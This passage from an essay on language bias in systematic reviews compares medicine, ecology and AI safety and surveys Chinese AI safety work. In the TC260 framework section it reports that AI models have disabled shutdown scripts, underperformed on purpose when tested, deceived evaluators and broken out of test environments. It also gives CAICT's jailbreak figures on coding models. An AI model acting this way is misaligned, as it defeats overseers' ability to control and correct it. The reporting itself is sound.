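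This doesn't make English-only reviews safer in general, because a reviewer can't tell from the English papers which process dominates. In *Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses of Gene-Disease Associations*, Tang (2005) concluded that reviews limited to internationally accessible studies are probably biased and that reviews limited to local studies could be worse. Tang also concluded that even a review of all published studies would normally overestimate the effect. Reviewers who search only in Chinese face the same problem. In the safeguard example, they would estimate 25 points instead of 37.

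In AI safety, it isn't clear what counts as a positive result. Researchers who propose a defense want to show that it works, while researchers who propose an attack want to show that defenses fail. If both groups send their best results to English-language venues, English papers on defenses will make models look too safe and English papers on attacks will make them look too vulnerable. A review that combines the two could be wrong in either direction. The direction of the error in a map of the field depends more on which subjects researchers write about for readers at home.

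### How to bound the error without reading the missing papers

Reviewers who can't read the omitted papers can still ask how different those papers would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Let T be the threshold at which the conclusion changes. Setting the complete estimate equal to T and solving for θ_N gives the break-even average of the omitted studies:

θ_N = θ_E − (θ_E − T) ÷ w

Suppose that a company will deploy the safeguard if it reduces harmful answers by at least 30 points. The English estimate is 40, and the omitted studies would have 20% of the weight. The break-even average is 40 − 10 ÷ 0.2 = −10. The omitted studies would have to find, on average, that the safeguard increased harmful answers by 10 points, which is hard to believe of something that works well in English. The decision would be much less secure with a higher threshold or a larger missing literature:

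| Weight of omitted studies | Break-even average, threshold of 30 | Break-even average, threshold of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −60 | 20 |
| 20% | −10 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 36 |

This requires an estimate of w, which reviewers could get roughly by counting the matching records in a Chinese database. They could use a deliberately high figure to be safe. Then they have to judge whether the break-even average is plausible. In *ROB-ME*, Page and colleagues similarly ask whether including results that reviewers know to be missing would notably change the pooled estimate, given those results' likely weight and direction.

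Bounds on shares require less judgment, because no share can be below 0% or above 100%. If 80% of the English papers are about robustness and a fifth of all papers are missing, the true share must be between 64% and 84%, so "most" is correct whatever the missing papers contain. If only 54% of the English papers are about robustness, the range is 43% to 63%, and "most" is wrong if fewer than 34% of the missing papers are about robustness.

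Another approach is to count how many studies with no effect it would take to overturn a result, a number known as the fail-safe N. If 40 equally weighted English studies average 40 points, 14 such studies would bring the average below 30. Researchers disagree about how large the fail-safe N should be. *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people learn to categorize sounds, used a lower limit of 30% of the included studies and an upper limit of five times their number. For 40 studies, the limits would be 12 and 200, so a fail-safe N of 14 would exceed only the lower one.

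Statisticians have also worked out worst cases. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, explain a bound that John Copas and Dan Jackson published in 2004. If every study has the same standard deviation σ, which combines chance with real differences between studies, the bound is:

|bias| ≤ σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ p

Here p is the share of studies included in the review, whereas earlier it was the chance of missing one. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. When p is 0.8, the bound is 0.35σ, so with a σ of 15 points the English-only estimate can be wrong by at most about 5 points. In the worst case, the missing fifth are the studies with the lowest results. They would then average about 14 points, and the complete estimate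 would be about 35, still above the threshold of 30.

The bound assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be in the review as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and they propose a wider bound for such cases. Leaving out a language creates a further problem because the bound treats all the studies as coming from one normal distribution, whose spread reviewers usually have to estimate from the studies they have. If the safeguard works much worse in Chinese than in English, the omitted results may fall outside the range expected from the English studies, and the real error could be larger than the bound.

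Different statistical models can also give very different answers. *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analysis of sparse data* (2024) uses three models to recalculate a pooled effect from 18 published studies, assuming increasing numbers of missing studies. Under two of the models, the result is no longer statistically significant once eight studies are missing, while under the third, at least 18 must be missing. Page and colleagues therefore recommend using such methods only to test how robust a result is, not to calculate a "true" effect.

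If a review finds that 90% of 50 guidelines agree, the true share would be below 75% only if the reviewers had missed more than ten dissenting guidelines. Claims that no studies exist are the hardest to protect. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of missing each study, independently of the others. Finding nothing is then good evidence that there aren't five studies, because the chance of missing all five is only 3%. It is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the search would miss a single study half the time. If all the studies are in a language that the reviewers excluded, the search would find nothing however many there were.

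## What medicine and ecology found when they added the missing studies

Researchers in medicine and ecology have measured how reviews change when they leave out non-English studies. In mainstream medicine, the conclusions usually stay the same unless most of the evidence was non-English. The few tests in ecology found larger effects, and in one case an average changed from negative to positive. AI safety resembles both fields in some ways, but the usual kind of AI safety review is closer to those in ecology.

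### Two ways to measure the effect

Some researchers compare papers in two languages to see how much the results differ. Others take finished reviews that include studies in several languages, remove the non-English ones and recalculate the results to directly measure the error from leaving them out.

Egger and colleagues compared randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, published in German with trials published in English by the same first authors around the same time. They found the German reports by searching five leading German-language journals by hand, and the English ones by searching Medline, an index of medical papers. Of the 62 pairs they found, they excluded 19 because the two papers were duplicates and three because they lacked the necessary statistics. In the remaining 40 pairs, 62% of the English papers reported a statistically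 significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if the treatment had no effect, compared with 35% of the German papers.

Both papers in a pair had the same first author, so the gap can't be due to better researchers writing in English. Design and quality were similar in the two languages, and a significant result was the only characteristic that predicted publication in English. But 40 pairs is a small sample. Egger and colleagues estimated that a significant result multiplied the odds of publication in English by 3.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 11.3, so the true effect could be slight or very large. They also looked only at how often results were significant, so their figures can't be used to work out how far off a pooled estimate would be.

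*Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used trial registries, which list trials whether or not anyone publishes them, to identify 891 drug trials sponsored by researchers in mainland China. The study then searched three English-language and four Chinese-language databases for the resulting articles. By August 2019, 470 of the trials had led to a journal article, 368 in English and 102 in Chinese. Among published trials with positive results, 85% appeared in English, compared with 62% of those with negative results.

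Their data also show how much a reviewer would gain by dropping a language rule. Two of the trials had no clear result, which leaves 468:

| What the reviewer accepts and searches | Trials found | Share with positive results |
|---|---|---|
| English articles only | 366 | 75.4% |
| Any language, English-language databases only | 393 | 72.5% |
| Any language, all seven databases | 468 | 69.0% |

An English-only reviewer would overstate the share of positive trials by 6.4 percentage points. Accepting articles in Chinese would reduce the error to 3.5 points. To remove the rest, the reviewer would have to search Chinese databases, because PubMed held only 22 of the 102 Chinese-language articles.

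Registered drug trials may not be typical of Chinese medical research. Jia and colleagues cite an unpublished estimate that researchers in China published as many as 44,000 trials in Chinese in 2016 and fewer than 1,000 in English. More than three quarters of the trials in their own sample were in English. If the estimate is even roughly right, the missing share is far larger for Chinese trials in general than for registered drug trials.

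### What happened when researchers recalculated medical reviews

*Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* (Jüni, Holenstein and colleagues, 2002) examined 50 medical meta-analyses that included trials in English and in other languages. Removing the non-English trials changed the pooled estimate by less than 5% in 29 of the meta-analyses. It made the treatment look less beneficial in 16 and more beneficial in the other five.

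On average, the non-English trials showed 16% more benefit than the English ones. The German pairs suggested the opposite, but the results of the two studies, both of which Egger worked on, are compatible because the comparisons differ. Each German trial was paired with an English one by the same first author, while Jüni and colleagues compared trials by different researchers. The non-English trials in this second comparison were smaller, with a median of 88 participants instead of 116, and tended to be of lower quality. Small or weak trials often exaggerate benefits, whatever their language.

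Later researchers mostly found that leaving out non-English studies had little effect. In *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses*, Morrison, Polisena and colleagues (2012) reviewed the tests available by then. Several of these researchers worked for the Canadian agency that had warned of erroneous conclusions from English-only reviews. None of the tests showed a major difference in pooled effects, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic bias in conventional medicine. Including studies in other languages did make the estimates more precise.

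*Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) examined 59 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews. Of the 2,026 publications in these reviews, 80 were not in English. Many of the 80 were secondary reports of studies that also had an English paper, so excluding them removed only 31 of the reviews' 1,281 studies. Removing those 31 studies changed the statistical significance of two of the 40 results they contributed to. The reviewers said they would have drawn the same conclusions, with less certainty.

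Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found no changed conclusions in 59 reviews, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They give an upper limit of 0.6% for the true rate of changed conclusions, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The limit should be about 6%, as their chart shows. Only 16 of the reviews lost any studies, so the conclusions of the other 43 could not have changed. Finding no changes in 16 reviews is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21% among reviews that lose a study.

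Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues (2017), in *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, recalculated the main result of 129 Cochrane reviews relevant to children. Nearly all the reviewers had looked for non-English studies, but only 15 of the reviews included any. When those studies were removed, the difference was negligible or small in nine of the 15, moderate in two and large in two, and the other two had no data left. One of those two was on Chinese medicinal herbs for influenza, and neither of its two studies was in English.

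*Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) combined eight earlier tests. In the five that provided figures on statistical significance, leaving out non-English studies changed it in 23 of 259 meta-analyses, or 9%. Usually a significant result stopped being significant, and the reviews' conclusions stayed the same. Dobrescu and colleagues concluded that an English-only rule has little impact. But the GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, notes in its summary of their work that the effect appears greater in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research is in other languages.

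Mheissen, Spineli and colleagues (2024) found only 14 suitable meta-analyses for *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews*. In these, non-English studies showed effects about 0.29 standard deviations larger than English ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 smaller to 0.63 larger, so chance could explain the difference.

*Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 reports by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. Leaving out the non-English publications changed the conclusions of four reports, on 13 outcomes in total. For 12 of them, no evidence was left to analyze. The thirteenth was pain after shoulder surgery, for which one study in English and one in German had conflicting results on a device that moves the joint. Without the German study, the device appeared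 to help.

| Test | Reviews or meta-analyses | Non-English share | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jüni and colleagues | 50, all with non-English trials | 19% of trials | Estimate changed by at least 5% in 21 |
| Hartling and colleagues | 129 | 4% of studies | Large change in two, no data left in two |
| Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues | 59 | 4% of publications | No change in conclusions |
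| Hausner and colleagues | 70 | 5% of publications | Conclusions changed in four |

Ten publications caused the changes that Hausner and colleagues found, and seven of them were in Chinese. IQWiG had included only 30 Chinese-language publications in all. It has limited its searches to English and German since September 2018, so its newer reports would miss such studies.

All these tests can remove only studies that reviewers have already found, and most reviewers search only English-language databases. Jia and colleagues argue that such tests therefore measure only a fraction of language bias. The number of studies missed can be large. The Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* added a Chinese database to its search because its previous version had included many studies from China. In the update, 133 of the 267 studies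 were in Chinese. Physical rehabilitation is conventional medicine, so alternative medicine is not the only exception.

The other example is acupuncture. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias*, examined 84 Cochrane reviews. Chinese-language trials made up 54% of the trials in reviews that used Chinese databases and 15% in the rest. They also showed larger benefits. If trials in other languages found that acupuncture reduced the odds of a poor outcome by 20%, for example, one would expect Chinese-language trials to find a reduction of about 59%. This comparison is based on 15 reviews, and the size of the gap is uncertain.

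### Positive results in Chinese research

Larger effects in Chinese-language studies may not be credible. In *Do certain countries produce only positive results?*, Vickers and colleagues read the Medline abstracts of 405 trials of treatments other than acupuncture. The new treatment came out ahead in 75% of the trials published in England, 89% in Japan, 95% in Taiwan, 97% in Russia and 99% in China. Every acupuncture trial from China was positive. Treatments don't work that reliably, and Vickers and colleagues suggest the cause is publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished.

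Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 161 Chinese studies of genes and diseases. Of these, 48% had significant results, compared with 18% of the studies from elsewhere. The Chinese studies should have found fewer significant results because they were smaller, with a median of 146 participants compared with 268. Pan and colleagues calculated that if the large effects reported in China were real, about 57 of the Chinese studies should have reached significance, but 78 did.

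Genetic differences between populations are unlikely to explain why the Chinese studies found larger effects. The effects were larger for almost every gene tested, and Tang found it hard to imagine a combination of genetics, patient selection and study design that would always push results the same way. Also, none of the five studies of Chinese people living outside China had a significant result.

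Reviewers who searched only PubMed would not have avoided the problem, because the Chinese studies in that English-language index were more exaggerated than the rest. Of the 20 indexed there, 65% reported statistically significant results, compared with 46% of the 141 Chinese studies that were not.

Both studies are old, and the pattern may have changed. In the registered drug trials that Jia and colleagues followed, 55 of the 102 Chinese-language articles reported negative results. Across both languages, 69% of the published trials were positive, which is below the 75% that Vickers and colleagues found for England. Registration may help because it makes a missing result easier to notice. Unregistered trials could still follow the old pattern, so the newer figure doesn't show that Chinese medical research as a whole has changed.

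### Are non-English studies worse?

Some reviewers leave out Chinese-language studies because they doubt the quality of the research. *Bibliometric and content analysis of the Cochrane Complementary Medicine Field specialized register* cites a telephone survey of researchers in China who had described their trials as randomized. The interviewers could confirm randomization for only 7% of the trials. Li and colleagues judged that 97% of Chinese-language acupuncture trials, compared with 51% of other acupuncture trials, might be biased because patients or staff could have known who received the real treatment. IQWiG had rated all ten publications that changed its conclusions as highly biased.

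The concern applies more to some languages than to others. Egger and colleagues found similar quality in German and English papers. *Adherence to published standards of reporting* (1998) compared 32 German and 89 English trial reports and found no difference in how completely they described their methods.

Even for Chinese research, language and indexing are poor guides to the quality of a single study. Pan and colleagues call it unfair to judge research by its region, and some of their data support this. Among the Chinese studies they reviewed, researchers had checked that the comparison group was suitable in 92% of those outside PubMed but only 65% of those in PubMed. Disease definitions were also less careful in the indexed studies. But the only three studies that mentioned keeping laboratory staff unaware of who was ill were in PubMed.

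Another reply, from Li and colleagues, is that weak methods exaggerated the benefits of acupuncture in trials published in other languages too. They found no evidence that this happened more often in Chinese-language trials, but their comparisons involved few trials, so they could easily have missed a difference. They suggest that acupuncture may work better in Chinese patients, because the effects were still larger in Chinese populations when they used only trials with a low risk of bias. But careful methods within a trial don't prevent publication bias, and Vickers and colleagues' results make publication bias a serious alternative explanation.

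These replies show that a language rule is a crude way to control quality, because it removes good Chinese studies and keeps bad English ones. They don't show that Chinese trials are as good as others, but reviewers can apply the same quality criteria to every study and calculate the result with and without the weak ones.

### Larger effects in ecology

Non-English research makes up a much larger share of the literature in ecology and conservation. In their 2016 survey, Amano and colleagues found that 35.6% of 75,513 conservation documents published in 2014 were not in English.

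Konno and colleagues wanted to recalculate ecological meta-analyses without their Japanese studies. They looked for meta-analyses by teams with at least one member at a Japanese institution, since such teams could presumably read Japanese. They found 40 articles, but 36 included only English studies and one included only Japanese studies. The remaining three contained four meta-analyses with enough data in both languages.

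The clearest change was in the meta-analysis on abandoned rice fields, where Japanese studies supplied 81% of the data. On average, the English studies showed a benefit to biodiversity, but the Japanese studies showed harm, and including them reversed the overall result. The two groups of studies covered different animals, plants and landscapes, and the gap largely disappeared when Konno and colleagues accounted for these differences.

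A second meta-analysis examined how light affects the lifespan of leaves. Studies published in English showed an effect 23% stronger than those published in Japanese and 7% stronger than all the studies combined. The gap remained after Konno and colleagues adjusted for plant family, country and measurement conditions, as one would expect if researchers send their stronger results to English-language journals.

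The other two meta-analyses were about thinning forests, and neither showed a significant difference between languages in the main analysis. But when Konno and colleagues used only the data with a reported measure of spread, a difference appeared for plants on the forest floor, where the effect was about four times as large in the Japanese studies. They suspect that some Japanese researchers had counted repeated measurements from the same site as independent.

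Four meta-analyses are too few to show how often language matters in ecology, and some contained very few studies. All 34 Japanese estimates on leaves came from just two papers. Estimates from the same paper may not be independent, which could also have made the tests too likely to show a difference. Konno and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Still, the change in direction for rice fields does not depend on a significance test.

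Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, had far more data but asked instead what studies in other languages add to the evidence about which conservation measures work. Native speakers screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals in 16 languages, including Chinese, and found 1,234 relevant studies. An existing database held 4,412 comparable studies in English, so the non-English studies made up 22% of the combined total.

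Amano and colleagues divided the world map into two-degree squares. The English studies covered 952 squares, and the non-English ones added 238, an increase of 25%. The non-English studies also provided evidence on 217 bird species that the English studies had not covered, an increase of 32%, along with 64 mammals and nine amphibians. In 10 of the 16 languages, researchers tended to use weaker study designs than in English. Amano and colleagues did not calculate pooled effects, so their results show gaps in coverage but cannot show whether English studies overestimate how well conservation works.

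Langdon's *Tackling potential bias in global biodiversity indicators* (2025) discusses a 2025 study in which Serrano and colleagues argue that non-English studies help reduce bias in biodiversity data.

### Why medicine and ecology differ

Part of the difference is the amount of missing research. Excluding non-English studies removed only 2.4% of the studies in the 59 Cochrane reviews, but it would remove 22% of the conservation evidence. The non-English share in medicine is low partly because of the databases reviewers chose to search, as the stroke and acupuncture reviews show, so the real gap between the two fields may be smaller.

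Subject matter is another reason. Medical researchers study one species, and a drug that works in Munich will probably work in Manchester. Ecologists study many species in particular places. *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation* notes, for example, that most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese. According to Konno and colleagues, international journals may reject such work as too local. Some Japanese researchers also prefer to publish in Japanese because they want local officials and conservation workers to read their work.

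Medical trials are also more standardized than ecological studies. Reviewers usually pool trials that compare similar treatments and measure similar outcomes, so a missing trial often repeats what others have already tested. Ecologists combine studies that cover different organisms and habitats and use different methods, so a missing study is more likely to contain something no other study does.

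These reasons also explain the exceptions in medicine. Acupuncture research is concentrated in China, and Hausner and colleagues recommend searching in other languages when a treatment is available mainly in one region. One of their examples is a German knee device that is hardly sold elsewhere.

### Which field AI safety resembles

No one knows what share of AI safety research is missing from English-language reviews. For technical research, it could be as low as in medicine, since Schoeberl and colleagues found Chinese titles or abstracts on only 1% of papers at leading AI conferences. They found them on 26% of papers across AI research as a whole, which is closer to the share in conservation. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which reviews 383 papers, would lack about 10 papers if its missing share were the same as in the 59 Cochrane reviews, and about 107 if it were the same as in conservation.

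AI safety research covers both universal and local subjects. An attack on a widely used language model can work the same way in Beijing and Toronto, much as a drug does. Chinese regulations, hospital software and police systems are more like rice fields in ecology, because researchers abroad have less reason to study them and often can't get the data. People who write about them in Chinese also want to reach local decision-makers, as Japanese conservation scientists do.

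AI safety is less standardized than medicine. Researchers test different models with different attacks, and they disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Models also change within months. A missing paper on a Chinese model may therefore be the only one of its kind, even if hundreds of papers cover similar attacks.

The purpose of the reviews matters most, because the medical tests measured changes in pooled effects, while AI safety reviewers mostly map topics, classify risks and look for gaps. Dobrescu and colleagues' figure of 9% therefore has no clear meaning for an AI safety review. The work by Amano and colleagues is a better guide because they measured coverage and found that studies in other languages filled many gaps. They caution that the importance of non-English research varies by discipline, and that such research may add little on a very specific question but much to a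 broad description.

The medical evidence on positive results is harder to apply to AI safety. Egger and colleagues' explanation depends partly on journals preferring significant results. AI researchers can post a disappointing result on arXiv in English without persuading an editor, so this form of bias could be weaker in AI safety. But the field has nothing like the trial registries that Jia and colleagues used, so it would be hard to tell which results never appeared. Medical trials from before 1995 also don't justify assuming that Chinese AI papers exaggerate.

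The speed of AI research is another reason not to rely too heavily on the medical results. *Lessons from COVID-19 to future evidence synthesis efforts*, a reply to Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, argues that the pandemic showed why reviewers should not ignore studies in other languages. Many of the earliest papers on the disease were in Chinese. English studies usually catch up in an established field, but a review of a new AI system may be published before they do.

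Medicine is therefore the better comparison for a narrow technical question that many groups have studied, such as how well a common defense stops attacks on language models. Ecology is the better comparison for maps of the field, claims about gaps, and reviews of policy or deployment. Most of the AI safety reviews discussed earlier fit the comparison with ecology, so the reassuring results from medicine give them little support.

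No one seems to have run either kind of test on AI safety. Researchers can't remove the Chinese-language papers from existing reviews and recalculate the results, because those reviews include few or none.

A direct comparison would be easier. Researchers could draw a random sample of safety papers from CNKI, sort them by the eight types of risk used in *AI Safety for Everyone*, and compare the shares with those of the 383 papers in that review. If a topic made up 30% of the Chinese literature, a sample of 200 papers would let them estimate that share to within about six percentage points. They could also pair Chinese and English safety papers by the same researchers, as Egger and colleagues did with German trials.

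## What Chinese-language work on AI safety contains

Chinese groups publish most of their technical AI safety research in English, so people who read only English are more likely to miss legal and policy articles, reports by government think tanks, and the results of tests that those think tanks run on Chinese models. Some observers think people abroad are overlooking a substantial body of work. Others argue that there is little to overlook, or that much of it is about political control of content.

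### How much already exists in English

Technical papers are the easiest to find. Concordia AI picked out 13 papers by Chinese groups, published between June and September 2025, in one issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Their subjects include protein design and stopping people from retraining open models for harmful uses. All 13 have English titles, and at least seven are preprints on arXiv. Concordia writes the newsletter for English readers, which may have affected its choice of papers, but the pattern matches what Schoeberl and colleagues found at leading conferences.

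Legal scholars write more for readers in China. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a comprehensive AI law in a long academic journal essay. According to another issue of *AI Safety in China*, Zhou wants to give the central government a "safety valve", the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific AI technologies if they pose extreme risks, with strict conditions on when it can be used. Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want a permanent center to assess the risks of open-source models. They propose sorting models into three tiers by capability and potential spread. Most readers abroad will know these proposals only from a paragraph or two in a newsletter.

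Some of the same people also publish in English. In 2025 Zhou and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two unofficial proposals for an AI law, wrote an article in *Science* with other Chinese experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They suggested a more cautious approach to frontier models and urged Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures. The article shows that Zhou takes extreme risks seriously, but the detailed case for a power to halt development is in the Chinese essay.

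Official documents meant partly for foreign readers are often published in both Chinese and English. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control has an English version, and so does a report from that month's World Internet Conference, which the country's internet regulator organizes. The conference report, written by experts, warned of risks to human survival and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. But the official summaries of the main conference sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. Someone who read only the translated report could overestimate how much attention Chinese leaders were paying to AI safety.

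In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines for companies on responding to AI emergencies. The guidelines cover illegal or harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but do not mention loss of control over AI. They sort incidents into four levels of severity. One example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

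| Kind of document | Usual language | What readers of English can get |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | English | Full text, often as a free preprint |
| Articles on ethics and law | Chinese | Newsletter summaries, and some English articles by the same scholars |
| Think-tank reports | Chinese | Newsletter summaries and a few full translations |
| National policy frameworks | Chinese, sometimes with English | Full text of the main framework on AI safety |
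| Technical standards and guidelines | Chinese | Mostly summaries |
| Results of government-backed tests | Chinese | Summaries, usually without the names of the models |

### CAICT's ranking of risks

CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, helps write national standards and tests models, so its opinions have some influence on what Chinese companies do. It released a 58-page report on AI safety on November 24, 2025, following others in 2023 and 2024.

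CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that current systems already cause get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but relatively mild. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, gets medium-to-low priority, as does the risk that such systems become self-aware. CAICT considers both potentially very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

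CAICT's explanation of its position on loss of control was at first available only in Chinese. A reader who saw only the words "medium-to-low" might wrongly conclude that CAICT thinks loss of control would do little damage, while one who knew only that CAICT had warned about it might wrongly think it was an urgent concern in Beijing. Concordia soon published an English summary. A full translation appeared in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in March 2026, almost four months after the original.

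Even the complete report is an imperfect guide to the institute's views. It doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed their importance in public. Concordia found the omission surprising. A reviewer with an accurate translation would still be wrong to code the report as evidence that CAICT has no interest in biological misuse.

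### CAICT's tests of fifteen coding models

The same report gives the full results of tests on 15 open-source models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (now also called Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as hallucinations (invented output) and faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

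When people without expertise asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT found that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. In another test, CAICT asked the models to make existing code malicious, and they resisted 53.7% of the time.

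These figures would be useful to a reviewer studying how easily amateurs can get attack code from open models. But CAICT withholds most of the models' names, so the reviewer could not say which model performed worst, and the tests are hard to repeat.

Other results in the report are harder to interpret. CAICT writes that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on "sensitive categories", which it called a new type of content security risk.

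Even specialists who read Chinese can miss such material. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. Ding concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed to focus largely on hallucinations, but later found its coding tests and published a correction. The first impression was partly right, since a later issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that CAICT's 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, less than originally planned.

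CAICT widened the benchmark in February 2026. Version 2.0 adds self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and it is not clear when it will test the rest. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks.

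CAICT may not remain the only official source of such results. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which issued the emergency guidelines, drafts China's national standards on cybersecurity and AI safety. It also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version came out in 2024 and the second in 2025. TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

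TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Application risks arise when people or AI agents use the technology. The third group covers effects on society and the environment, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Version 3.0 describes models that resist their operators by gaining access to systems without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities or refusing instructions. A separate box describes industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems outside it. In the preface, TC260 notes that AI has begun to improve itself and calls for vigilance about whether people will be able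 to predict and control where this leads.

Official Chinese documents therefore do address these problems, contrary to what an English-only reader might assume. But TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new technology under supervision. The framework does not propose slowing down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

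Language isn't much of an obstacle, because the document includes a complete English version. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discussed it in English two days after its release. The framework classifies AI risks, so it is the kind of document that Slattery and colleagues collect for the AI Risk Repository, and their English-only rule would not exclude it. But a government framework is unlikely to appear in the databases they searched, so they would probably find it only through an expert or a citation.

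TC260 calls the last group of risks 衍生, which appears in the English table of contents as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. A reader who searches the English text for only one of these words could miss part of the discussion.

The framework also includes risks that few researchers elsewhere would classify as safety risks. Under supply chain security, TC260 lists the risk of countries using export controls to cut off access to chips and software. A reviewer who copied the categories without reading the descriptions might count this as research on technical failures.

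It also matters which version of the framework a reviewer uses, because the risks it covers have changed. In 华侨网's interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks, while version 2.0 paid more attention to wider effects such as those on jobs and ethics. Version 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI, such as robots, their own categories because agents can now cause harm in the physical world. Wen adds that the framework isn't binding law, although regulators can use it to judge companies.

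The framework and the CAICT report came out less than ten months apart and leave different impressions of how seriously China takes loss of control. They don't contradict each other, because CAICT was ranking a danger from future AGI and TC260 was describing behavior that companies had already reported. But a reviewer who found only the CAICT report would have an outdated picture of official thinking.

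### Debates among Chinese scholars

Two studies in English summarize large amounts of Chinese academic and scientific opinion. Junhua Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) is a systematic review of how scholars in China write about AI ethics. Zhu asked which problems they discuss, which solutions they prefer and whose voices dominate.

The scholars' concerns about short-term problems were mostly the same as those in international ethics guidelines. Their views on the long-term effects of AI differed more, and Zhu thinks these differences need to be understood in their cultural context. The scholars also tended to prefer binding regulation to weak ethical guidelines. Men and people at elite universities dominated the debate, which Zhu notes is not unique to China.

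Zhu's findings suggest that Chinese scholars have written a good deal about AI ethics and share some concerns with scholars abroad. Someone who reads only English might assume otherwise, and would be especially likely to miss the preference for binding rules. Jobin and colleagues' comparison of ethics guidelines was poorly suited to finding this preference, because scholars who think guidelines are too weak may not write any.

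Zhu's study came out in 2022, so most of the literature it covers is older than today's chatbots. The preference for regulation still isn't a consensus. Zhou Hui, who wants a comprehensive AI law, acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one.

The other study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) by William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, is about how to build general AI. It is based on public statements and research by leading Chinese scientists and on government announcements. Hannas and colleagues found prominent scientists who doubt that large language models alone will lead to general AI. They also found that China invests in language models while supporting other approaches, including some that imitate the brain more closely. They contrast this with the United States and Europe, where large companies have concentrated on language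 models.

A reader who knows Chinese AI only through DeepSeek and Qwen would miss this side of the country's research. That research could matter for safety because some safety methods depend on how language models work. For example, researchers often look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which they could not do with a system that doesn't reason in words.

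Scientists who doubt that general AI is near may still think that AI is dangerous. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua, predicted in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous AGI would take another 15 to 20 years and need advances in robotics and biology as well as information processing. In the same lecture, Zhang warned that the threat of people using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium.

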